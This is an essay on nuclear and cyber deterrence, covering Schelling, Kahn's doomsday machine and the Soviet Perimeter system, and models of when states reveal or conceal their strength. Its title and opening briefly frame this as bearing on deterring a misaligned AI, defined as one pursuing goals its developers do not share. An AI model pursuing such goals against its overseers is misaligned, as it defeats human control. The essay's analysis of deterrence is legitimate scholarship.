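# Revealing and hiding military capabilities in nuclear and cyber deterrence, and what carries over to a misaligned AI

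## What is deterrence, and why does it depend on what the other side knows?

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by leading them to expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. The prospect of prison deters crime in this way, but the word is mainly a term in military strategy. NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025), a set of lecture notes, dates the military use to the years just before the First World War, when strategists applied the term to the alliances with which Britain, France and Russia hoped to restrain Germany. Nuclear weapons later made deterrence central to military strategy. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) describes how attention shifted from defence to deterrence because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could stop the other from devastating its homeland.

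Deterrence depends on what the enemy expects, so a government that wants to prevent a battle has to let the enemy know what it would face, whereas a general who wants to win one has good reason to keep his best weapons secret. But some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. This problem has come up with submarines, nuclear doctrine and cyber weapons. It also bears on whether people could deter a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users do not share.

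Much of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He observed that military planners traditionally study what an enemy can do rather than what it intends. Deterrence is about both sides' intentions, and he thought the hardest part was conveying one's own.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling contrasts deterrence with brute force, which needs nothing from its target and so works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. A threat works only on someone who has something to lose, understands which behaviour will bring the harm, and believes that behaving otherwise will avert it. Someone who is certain to die whatever he does has no reason to comply. If a threat succeeds, nobody has to carry it out, so its whole effect takes place in the target's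 mind. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that military professionals dislike Schelling's idea that coercion needs the enemy's cooperation, because they believe that they should hold the initiative.

### Punishment and denial

A state can discourage an attack by threatening harm in return (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). The distinction is usually credited to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* uses it to analyse the Western alliance.

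Schelling's example of pure punishment is the American threat to destroy Soviet society after a surprise attack. A hundred million deaths would not stop the attack itself, especially if they came afterwards. A 1957 article by John Foster Dulles, which Schelling quotes, describes deterrence by denial. Dulles, the US Secretary of State, had introduced the doctrine of "massive retaliation" three years earlier, but he now hoped that the countries around the Soviet Union and China would acquire forces able to stop a conventional invasion. An aggressor would then have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war itself. Many forces provide some of both denial and punishment, since a successful defence also kills attackers.

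Success is measured differently in the two cases. Schelling remarks that a jail meant to keep criminals off the street is judged by how many it holds, while one meant to frighten people out of crime is judged by how few it has to hold.

### Capability, will and belief

Henry Kissinger, later US Secretary of State, described deterrence in 1960 as a product of three factors: capability, the will to use it, and the adversary's belief in both. The naval strategist Holmes (2020) uses this formula to discuss secret weapons in *Article Review 145*. He stresses that capability means the ability to do something, as distinct from the hardware. The capability of an amphibious ship, for example, is landing troops on a hostile coast.

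Because deterrence is a product, it is zero if any one factor is zero. Schelling illustrates this with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives and walks past the London police unharmed. He carries a flask of nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the detonator. He explains that the means to kill are by themselves "absolutely nothing in the way of protection". He is safe because the police believe he would set it off.

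Taken literally, though, the product is wrong when capability is zero. The result is then zero, yet a bluff can deter as long as the other side believes it. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling suspects that Khrushchev may have had no missiles able to reach Washington at the time. Whether a threat deters depends only on what the other side believes when it decides. Capability and will matter because they ordinarily produce that belief, and because they determine what happens if the threat fails.

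### The basic inequality

A little arithmetic makes this exact. Suppose an attacker would gain G if nobody effectively opposed it, and would lose L if the defence or the reprisal worked. Staying at peace counts as zero. Let q be the attacker's estimate of the probability that it will meet an effective response. Its expected gain from attacking is then

(1 − q) × G − q × L,

and this is positive only if

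q < G / (G + L).

With G = 2 and L = 8, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2. If an attacker puts the chance of an effective response at 0.1, it expects to gain 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so it attacks. If it puts the chance at 0.3, it expects 1.4 − 2.4 = −1, so it does not attack.

In this calculation, the attacker's decision depends on its estimate of q, the probability that the defender will respond, rather than on the true probability. If the attacker believes q is 0.1, it will attack even a defender that is certain to respond, and both sides will be worse off. A defender that would never respond is safe as long as the attacker believes q is 0.3.

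Threatening punishment raises L, which lowers the threshold. If L is 98 instead of 8, an attacker with G = 2 should hold back if it thinks the chance of reprisal is at least 2 per cent. This is why a nuclear threat can deter even if few people think it likely to be carried out. Denial mainly raises q. If the attacker loses nothing when an attack fails, L is zero and the threshold is 1, so denial alone deters only if failure is certain. In practice a failed attacker loses something, and the threshold lies between these two cases.

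*Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the early 1980s by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes the same comparison in words. The would-be attacker weighs the value of acting against the punishment it expects, which combines the cost it perceives with the probability it perceives. G and L are therefore beliefs too, and Jervis's cases show how badly a defender can misjudge them. In 1941 Japan's leaders were sure that bombing Pearl Harbor would bring the Americans into a war, but many thought the war would stay small and end in a settlement that left East Asia to Japan. Their q was high and their L far too low. Hitler likewise expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939, and doubted that they would go on once Poland had fallen. In the 1960s American officials took great care to make their threats against North Vietnam believable, but North Vietnam preferred the threatened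 war to giving up reunification.

Jervis nevertheless thinks that such errors about values probably matter less than errors about whether a threat is credible, though he concedes that scholars know remarkably little about how those judgements form. The record is also hard to interpret because a failure of deterrence results in a war, but showing that deterrence worked requires proving why something did not happen. NuclearPolicy101 compares this to dividing by zero, because nearly any answer is possible.

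The inequality also leaves out the fear of being attacked first. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the American research organisation RAND, considered a state that might strike because it expects to be struck. He calculated a "critical risk", the probability of an enemy first strike above which the state would rather go first. If peace is worth 100 to the Soviet Union, striking first 40, and being struck first 0, waiting is better as long as the Soviet estimate of the probability of an American attack stays below (100 − 40)/(100 − 0), or 60 per cent. If the United States then places missiles in Europe that are useful for a first strike but easy to destroy in one, the value the Soviet Union gives to being struck first might fall to −100. The critical risk would then drop to 60/200, or 30 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but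 Ellsberg used such missiles as an example of the same effect. The probability in his calculation has the opposite effect to q above, because a high value encourages an attack. A state that shows its strength therefore has to consider whether it is raising the other side's estimate of q or its estimate of the risk of being struck first.

### What a state can hide

A state may hide from its adversary what capabilities it has, when it would use them, and how determined it is. Each affects q differently.

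In the autumn of 1950, as United Nations forces under American command advanced through North Korea, China secretly moved its army in and attacked by surprise. Schelling writes that this gave China "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". He thinks that entering openly, early and in force might have persuaded the UN command to stop where it was, and that the secrecy was probably a mistake, though he allows that the Chinese leaders may have thought an accommodation was impossible.

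In 1954 Dulles proposed that the enemy should know the United States could retaliate massively, but not know in advance when, where or how it would. The enemy would then face some risk of retaliation for any provocation, but no definite risk for any particular one. Schelling preferred the position Dulles took in 1957. He argued that when a commitment is ill defined, the opponent expects the country that made it to look for a way out, and he thought the Soviets had probably reasoned this way before the Berlin Wall went up.

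A country's determination to fight can be unknown even when nobody is concealing it. Schelling writes that in May 1950 nobody could confidently have guessed that the United States would fight for South Korea, and a month later it did. The government had no settled policy, and its resolve depended on what the president would decide once the invasion came, so even an honest American official could have revealed little more than a guess.

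### Proof, words and costly acts

A state can also prove its weapons more easily than its intentions. Hard information is information the other side can verify, such as the number of missiles in an arsenal, which inspectors can count. Soft information is information it cannot verify, such as a leader's private intention to use them. But seeing a weapon does not always show what it can do. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's argument that Soviet warships of the Cold War looked formidable, with their missiles and guns crowded on deck, while American ships kept better missiles out of sight in their hulls. An observer could have verified everything in view and still wrongly concluded that the Soviet ships were better armed.

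Soft information is hard to convey credibly because a liar can use the same words as an honest speaker. A statement that someone can make without giving anything up is called cheap talk, and by itself it proves little. Schelling doubts that Moscow would have been wholly convinced if Washington had simply told it in the late 1940s that the United States was obliged to defend Europe.

Stationing troops in Europe made the American promise to defend it believable. The American garrison in West Berlin numbered about 7,000, or some 12,000 with the allied contingents, in a city surrounded by the Soviet army. Schelling writes of what such a force could do: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it all but impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* compare the troops in Europe to plate glass, which an attacker has to smash openly,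 and to a trip-wire that forces the Americans to respond. Stationing them was a costly signal, an act too damaging for an unresolved government to imitate. A government that meant to abandon Europe would hardly put its own soldiers in the way of the attack. Schelling adds that such an act not only reveals existing resolve but also creates the obligation, because it makes retreat so damaging.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, starts from the observation that the more carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener, the less plausible the threat is. His remedies include binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit that one loses by backing down, and being irrational or seeming to be.

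However, even costless diplomatic statements can change what states believe about each other's intentions, according to a formal model in the political scientist Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010). In the model, a threatened state can yield or stand firm, but it can also find new allies, build arms or strike first. A hostile statement may therefore provoke a reaction that the speaker would rather avoid, and a state with little at stake has less reason to run that risk. Still, a warning can fail. Before its surprise attack in Korea, China made what Schelling describes as a serious attempt to warn the Americans, who missed the message, misunderstood it or did not believe it. China had hidden the troops that might have confirmed the warning.

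### Weapons that depend on secrecy

China could have shown its army without weakening it much, apart from losing the surprise. The same is true of most weapons. The political scientists Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a new tank or missile still works after the enemy has learned of it. Its owner therefore loses little by parading it. Clandestine capabilities, by contrast, are military capabilities that lose much or all of their effect if the adversary learns how they work, because the adversary can then adopt a countermeasure, a change that makes them less effective.

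In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the United States took years to regain even part of its tracking ability.

A state with such a capability could lose its advantage by giving the adversary hard information about it. But the capability adds nothing to the adversary's q if the state keeps it secret, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. If the state merely claims that it can find the submarines, the adversary will probably not believe it, because a state without the capability could say the same. A demonstration would be convincing, but it would also prompt the adversary's engineers to start on a countermeasure. Holmes thinks a state can often show what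 it is able to do while keeping the technical data secret. How far this is possible depends on how much the adversary can work out just from knowing that the capability is possible.

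## What good is a doomsday machine that nobody knows about?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a rogue American commander sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then tells the president that his country has a Doomsday Machine, which will destroy all human life if a single nuclear bomb explodes on Soviet territory. His government had planned to announce it at a Party Congress the following Monday. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that such a machine loses its whole purpose if its owner keeps it secret. Slate likewise concludes that a secret doomsday machine cannot deter anyone and can only retaliate.

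In the basic inequality, a secret device does not change q, the attacker's estimate of the chance of an effective response, so an attacker that was going to attack still does. If the defender announces a device that is certain to respond and the attacker believes the announcement, q rises to 1, and no prize would make an attack worthwhile.

Secrecy also does harm when neither government wants a war. The president in Kubrick's film would have had far more reason to guard against a rogue commander if he had known that one bomb would end the world.

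### What Kahn wanted to show

Ellsberg recalls in *Omnicide*, an extract from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, that Kubrick took the idea from Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist with whom he had discussed it. Kahn described the machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He asks the reader to suppose that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Engineers might bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received data from hundreds of sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off. Apart from the risk of coding errors, Kahn thought this looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack, since a Soviet leader who ordered one would automatically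 kill himself and his people.

Handing the decision to retaliate to a computer solves the problem that a president might lose the will to do it. Kahn argued (in a passage included in Wohlstetter 2010) that if a president's anger subsided after an attack, he would see that revenge could not undo the damage and might prefer to make the best of a bad situation. An enemy who foresaw this would have reason to doubt the president's threat, but that reason would not apply to a computer programmed to retaliate.

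Kahn rejected the machine for the same reason. He thought that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. An announced doomsday machine would meet the first four requirements, but nobody could control it. A deterrent can fail, and if this one did, it would kill too many people and leave no chance to intervene. Kahn did not think it would be enough to let leaders decide whether to set it off. He doubted that the United States or its allies would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He expected most decision-makers to prefer a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodation to the point of surrender.

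He also imagined a version for use against lesser offences, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and warn that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The codes would clash immediately, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine.

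Kahn used the doomsday machine to argue against the view, common in 1960, that any nuclear war would automatically destroy both sides. He called a system that tried to guarantee this outcome a Homicide Pact Machine, and thought it had many of the doomsday machine's faults in a milder form. He suggested that policymakers found it less bizarre because the enemy's weapons, not their own, would kill them. He had once worried that some colonel would draw up a formal requirement for a doomsday machine, and was surprised to find that everyone thought the idea unacceptable. But anyone who rejected it had to explain why mutual homicide was an acceptable policy.

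In 1961 Kahn was sure that neither superpower had built a doomsday machine or would build one. Ellsberg thinks both now have one in effect. He applies the name to the whole apparatus of missiles, warning systems, war plans and trained people, because smoke from burning cities could block the sunlight and starve nearly everyone. The Soviet Union also built something closer to Kahn's design, at least in its wiring.

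### The Soviet system

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Nine years later Blair (1993) explained in a New York Times opinion article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, that the Soviets had been rehearsing a way to retaliate after a nuclear strike had killed their leaders. Bruce Blair, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details. The Soviets called the system Perimeter, but many people call it "Dead Hand".

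According to Blair, the general staff, the highest military body, first sends a message from its war room to a radio station in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allows the station to issue a launch order without further instructions. Electronic devices then detect whether the station has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby. If both have happened, the system assembles a launch order and transmits it through an underground antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.

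Radio-equipped rockets at those sites take off automatically, fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, and broadcast the order to fire. The nuclear missiles then launch without any action by local crews. In the 1984 test, one of these rockets launched first and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Beudot's student essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws heavily on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), states that development of Perimeter began in 1974 and that the system entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders of the early 1980s feared that American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could destroy Moscow within about six minutes. Such a strike might have prevented retaliation by killing everyone with the authority to order it. Perimeter made retaliation likely again,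 but an American planner who did not know about it would still have counted on killing the leadership to prevent retaliation.

### Did people still make the decision?

Blair called the system a doomsday machine. He wrote that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and the rest was "totally automated". A New York Times report, printed in the Roanoke Times (1993) the next day, added that if the system existed, it was the first known time anyone had prepared a machine to launch nuclear weapons.

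In Hoffman's version, as Beudot reports it, people make the final decision. The leadership had to give permission in advance, contact with political and military leaders had to fail, and sensors for light, radioactivity, ground shock and air pressure had to indicate a nuclear attack. Three duty officers in a deep underground bunker would then decide whether to launch the communications rockets. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the system, saw these officers as a "last layer of sanity". He thought they might refuse, since there would be little point in firing after half the globe had perished. Hoffman was less hopeful, and expected a well-drilled crew to push the button after completing its short checklist.

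Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks that people have confused Perimeter with Dead Hand, according to *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009), a post on the blog Sovietologist. Perimeter passes launch authority to a protected command centre if a strike kills the leadership, and people there still decide whether to launch. Dead Hand was a separate proposal from the mid-1980s for a fully automatic system, which the Soviet leadership rejected. An internal document from 1985 supports Podvig. In it, Oleg Belyakov, head of the Military Industry Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike. He would hardly have complained if Perimeter, which entered service that year, had already been fully automatic.

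Even insiders confuse the names. According to Rijmenants (2010), Vitalii Katayev, a former senior adviser to the Central Committee on the defence industry, described "Dead Hand" in a 1995 interview as one of two triggers for the communications rockets, which would make it part of a working system.

Blair and Podvig agree that missiles could leave their silos without their local crews, but they disagree about how the launch order itself came about. Even on Blair's account, the small team could presumably have refused to carry out its procedures. Yarynich's testimony and Belyakov's complaint make it likely that Perimeter needed a human decision, though the evidence is limited to a few documents and the memories of a few officials. Several later accounts also draw on Yarynich, directly or indirectly, so they add less independent evidence than they seem to. Hoffman's book quotes him, and he was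 a main source for Nicholas Thompson, whose 2009 article in *Wired* brought Perimeter back to public attention. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), which also reports that the system was not totally automatic, relies on Thompson.

The officers' freedom to refuse would have weakened an announced threat only slightly. Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that even a small chance of it can deter, so an attacker would have to be almost certain that the officers would refuse before an attack made sense. If the Americans had known about Perimeter, it could have deterred them nearly as well as Kahn's machine while still leaving someone able to refuse.

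### Why did the Soviet Union keep it secret?

In a radio interview published by KPBS (2009), Thompson said that the Soviets were extremely secretive in general and had not even told their own arms negotiators about the machine. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet negotiator at the time, confirmed this to Thompson, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009).

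Habit can explain why Soviet leaders normally kept silent, but they broke the habit when they saw an advantage. In 1959 Khrushchev boasted of rockets that would fly automatically, though the Soviet Union had none. A quarter-century later his successors had a system much closer to the one he had described, and they did not mention it. At least one of their advisers understood the value of publicity, since Belyakov's document specifies, in parentheses, that the Soviet Union should notify the adversary of the automatic system he wanted.

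Thompson also suggested that the Americans would have had a better chance to disable, trick or destroy Perimeter if they had known about it. The design he describes makes this plausible. The system shut itself off if it could still reach the defence ministry, so an attacker might have killed the leaders and then imitated their signal. The attacker might also have aimed extra warheads at the radio station.

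The United States also prepared for a strike on Washington. Its preparations included an airborne command post that it kept aloft throughout the Cold War, and it told the Soviets about the aircraft to deter them. This probably risked less than revealing Perimeter would have, because an aircraft in flight is harder to find and hit than a bunker. But the Soviet government could have announced Perimeter without disclosing its signals or the location of its bunkers. The danger of countermeasures is a good reason to hide the details of such a system, but a weaker reason to hide its existence.

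The Soviet government could have supported an announcement by explaining the 1984 test. American intelligence had tracked both missiles, so the explanation would have matched data the Americans had collected themselves. Without that support, an announcement might have sounded like another of Khrushchev's bluffs.

### A restraint on its owner

Thompson's other explanation is that Perimeter "was built to deter the Soviet Union" itself, by keeping Soviet leaders from launching on a false warning. Both superpowers had prepared to launch on warning, which means firing when radars and satellites report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Soviet leaders might have had ten minutes to decide whether their radars had picked up American missiles or a flock of geese. If they could count on retaliation even after their own deaths, they could wait to find out.

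Suppose that the leaders put the probability that a warning is genuine at w. If they launch and the warning is false, they have started a nuclear war for nothing, which is a loss of C. If they wait and the warning is genuine, they lose the chance to retaliate, which is a loss of R, unless a system that survives the attack retaliates for them. Let s be the probability that it does. Launching at once is then the better choice only if

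w × (1 − s) × R > (1 − w) × C,

which is the same as

w > C / (C + (1 − s) × R).

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 100 and R is 50. With no such system, s is 0 and the threshold is 100/150, or about 67 per cent. With a system that works nine times out of ten, the threshold is 100/105, or about 95 per cent. Leaders who were 80 per cent sure that an attack was under way would launch in the first case and wait in the second. The formula doesn't depend on what the Americans believe, so Perimeter could have restrained Soviet leaders even if no American had ever heard of it. But the formula assumes that the leaders wanted to retaliate. For Kahn's president, whose anger had subsided, R would be zero, and he would wait with or without a machine.

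There is some evidence that Soviet leaders wanted relief from this decision. A Soviet general who was present at a command exercise in 1972 said that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when his officers asked him to push a button, and that he asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) retells the general's account. Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military, though he had helped to build the system and had reason to view it favourably.

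A false alarm in 1995 suggests that Perimeter did not remove the pressure to launch quickly. On 25 January, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from off the coast of Norway, and President Boris Yeltsin followed its flight on the terminal in his nuclear briefcase. According to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Strategic Command and Control*, the Russians recognised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for deciding whether to launch. Russia still faced this deadline even though Perimeter had been in service for ten years. Two years later, in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) were still urging an end to keeping missiles constantly ready to fire.

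Perimeter works only after someone has turned it on, but *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a system that the leaders would activate as soon as they detected possible incoming missiles, so they could have done that in 1995 even if nobody expected a crisis that morning. Yeltsin's decision not to launch does not show that Perimeter influenced him.

The system could also launch weapons by accident. Blair thought it impossible to know how likely this was, but was sure that the risk rose in a nuclear crisis, which is when the general staff would switch the system on. RAND treats a false indication of attack by "Dead Hand" as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. Sovietologist considers Perimeter fairly safe, because it needs several layers of human authority as well as actual nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Explosions are harder to misidentify than radar blips, and Thompson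 thinks that on balance the system made both countries safer.

Even if he is right, this explains why a secret Perimeter was worth building, but not why the Soviets kept it secret. Announcing it would have deterred the Americans without making Soviet leaders any less patient. But if the Americans had learned that Soviet leaders felt able to wait, they might have expected a first strike to catch more Soviet missiles in their silos. No Soviet official appears to have given this as the reason, so habit and the fear of countermeasures remain the likelier explanations.

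### Known but not believed

Blair's article made the system public in October 1993, but some American intelligence officials said the available evidence did not support his account. Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found it "quite credible" and said many of the pieces had been known for some time. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, said his instinct was that the Soviets would not do such a thing, but that they had done other things people had thought they would never do.

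IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* calls Perimeter an open secret since 1993, yet it surprised James Woolsey, who was director of the CIA when Blair's article appeared. When Thompson told him about the system in 2009, Woolsey replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that. A researcher's article, without confirmation from the government that owned the system, had evidently not settled whether it existed. Russian officers still refused to discuss Perimeter in 2009, although Thompson's sources told him that it still existed, at a lower level of alert, and that Russia could turn it on.

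Press coverage has since given the system a reputation that probably exceeds what it can do. In November 2020, President Vladimir Putin urged his officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. The Moscow Times (2020) reported this and described "Perimeter", or "Dead Hand", as a Cold War system that would trigger missile launches automatically. A foreign government that believes this description will think retaliation is certain, even if three officers in a bunker could still refuse to launch.

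## Why would a strong state hide its strength?

The Soviet Union did not mention a system that might have frightened the Americans. Economic theory makes such silence look odd. If a state can prove how strong it is, its rivals should take silence as a sign of weakness, so every state with strength to show should reveal it. Economists call this unraveling.

### Unraveling

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of the argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom considers a salesman who earns more the more a customer buys. The salesman can withhold facts about his product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the customer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. If disclosing facts costs him nothing and the customer can tell when something is missing, she adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable.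 He can then do no better than tell her everything.

The same reasoning applies to states that can open their arsenals to inspectors. Suppose four kinds of state are equally common and would win a war with probabilities of 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent. A rival cannot tell which kind it faces, and it concedes more the stronger it thinks the other side is. If every state kept silent, the rival would assume the average, 50 per cent, so the strongest state would gain by letting inspectors in. The three silent states would then average 40 per cent, and the state with a 60 per cent chance would gain by disclosing too. That would leave an average of 30 per cent, so the state with a 40 per cent chance would also disclose. Only the weakest state would have nothing to gain, and the rival would know that a silent state had a 20 per cent chance of winning.

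Being vague about its strength does not help a state. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning could choose to prove only that its chance was at least 40 per cent, but a sceptical rival would then treat it as exactly 40.

A state is under less pressure to disclose its strength when its rival is only deciding whether to attack. If the rival would leave alone any state that it thought had more than a 45 per cent chance, all four states would be safe as long as they all kept quiet, because the rival would put each one's chance at the average of 50 per cent. The strongest would gain nothing by disclosing.

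Unraveling also requires the rival to know that the state has something to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that it breaks down when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows. And a government cannot disclose a decision it has not yet made, such as the American decision to defend South Korea.

The remaining assumptions are that the state can prove its claims without expense or risk, and without damaging the capability. All of these often fail between states. Inspectors cannot measure how well an army will fight or how long a population will tolerate a war, and no court punishes a government for false claims about its forces. Mobilising an army is more convincing than talk, but it is expensive and may start a war. Disclosure can also ruin the capability, as it did with American submarine tracking. A state may also keep quiet about weapons for fear of revealing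 aggressive intentions.

### Private information and the incentive to mislead

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational leaders would ever fight, since war destroys things the two sides could have shared. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, war looks worth $80 to both, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

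States can hold such incompatible expectations because each has information that the other lacks. Fearon does not think this explains war by itself. Unless something stopped them, the two governments could share what they know, agree on the odds, and find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

In his model, one state seizes part of a disputed territory, and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war. Suppose the whole territory is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and war would cost the first state 10. War would cost the second state either 10 or 40, with equal probability, and only the second state knows which. If its cost is 10, war is worth 40 to it, so it will let the first state take up to 60. If its cost is 40, war is worth only 10 to it, so it will give up as much as 90. The first state can take 60 without risking war. If it takes 90, it keeps 90 half the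 time and otherwise fights a war worth 40 to it, for an average of 65. It therefore takes 90, and war follows half the time.

In this model, a second state with a low cost of war would like to warn that it will fight, but a warning alone changes nothing. It has to send a costly signal, such as mobilising troops, which can itself raise the risk of war.

Fearon gives Japan, on the eve of its 1904 war with Russia, as an example of a state that was stronger than it looked. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war, which they saw as a costly diversion to the wrong part of the world. But they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the 1903 negotiations, because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. On 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff told the imperial council that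 Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" meant 95 per cent, then in Fearon's numerical example war would have looked worth $75 to Russia and $30 to Japan, which together is more than there was to divide.

The Japanese had better grounds for their estimate. Their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in north-east Asia, and they knew what a decade of reform and training had done for their own army. According to Fearon, nearly all historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its army was, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have been less likely to win.

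It is less clear how far Japan hid its strength on purpose. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who writes only that Russian contempt for the Japanese army "may" have come from a policy of concealment. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, knew much more about the army than other Europeans did. Japan presumably risked little by letting them see it, because they had no reason to prepare against it.

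Fearon acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out the theory of why states conceal their capabilities, as opposed to exaggerating them.

### Feigning weakness

Slantchev (2010) offers a theory of concealment in *Feigning Weakness*. A state in a crisis wants its opponent to think it is strong, because it will then get better terms. But if the crisis ends in war, the state is better off if its opponent thinks it is weak and has prepared less. The state has to choose how to behave before it knows whether there will be war.

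In the model, the first state knows whether it is strong or weak, but the second does not. The first state demands a share of a prize, and the second accepts or rejects. If it rejects, the two go to war, but the second state can buy extra arms before the fighting starts. These arms are worth buying only against a strong opponent.

Suppose that the prize is worth 100, that war costs each side 5, and that extra arms cost the second state 15. The first state's chances of winning are as follows. (These numbers are only an illustration, but they meet Slantchev's conditions.)

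| First state | Second state does not arm | Second state arms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 50% |
| Weak | 20% | 10% |

Arming gains the second state 30 points against a strong opponent and 10 against a weak one, but 15 points are subtracted for the arms themselves. Arming is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of facing a strong opponent is above 25 per cent. For a strong first state, war is worth 80 − 5 = 75 if the second state has not armed and 50 − 5 = 45 if it has.

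Now suppose the second state initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the first state is strong. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, a weak state always demands 40. A strong state demands 70 half the time and pretends to be weak by demanding 40 the other half. After a demand for 40, the second state lowers its estimate of the chance that the first is strong to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25 per cent, which is just low enough for it not to arm. It rejects that demand 40 per cent of the time. A demand for 70 reveals strength, so the second state rejects it 64 per cent of the time and arms whenever it does.

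A strong state does equally well either way:

demanding 70: 0.36 × 70 + 0.64 × 45 = 54

demanding 40: 0.60 × 40 + 0.40 × 75 = 54

A strong state that makes the modest demand gets worse terms if the second state accepts, but fares better in the war if the second state refuses. A weak state gains nothing by bluffing with a demand for 70, because that would probably lead to a war against an armed opponent.

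Unraveling is therefore incomplete. In the example with inspectors, a silent state was certainly weak, but here a quarter of the states that make the modest demand are strong. Slantchev warns against inferring that a state is weak because it did not send a costly signal that it could have sent.

His model also shows, to his surprise, that a strong state feigns weakness less often when surprise becomes more valuable. Suppose that the second state's arming reduced a strong state's chances to 40 per cent instead of 50. The second state would lose more by being unprepared, so it would arm as soon as it thought the probability of strength was above about 17 per cent. The strong state could then feign weakness only 30 per cent of the time without causing the second state to arm.

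In a second version, both sides choose how hard to fight, and each side's chance of victory is its share of the total effort. The more strongly the second state believes that its opponent is strong, the harder it fights, and the less the war is worth to that opponent. Slantchev therefore no longer has to assume that a strong state benefits from looking weak, because this follows from the model. But in this version a strong state no longer makes a modest demand to lure its opponent into a war that the strong state prefers to modest terms. Slantchev suspects that this is only because of the formula he chose for the chance of victory. Until someone shows that, his model gives more support to the claim that strong states sometimes hide their strength than to the claim that they hide it in order to be attacked.

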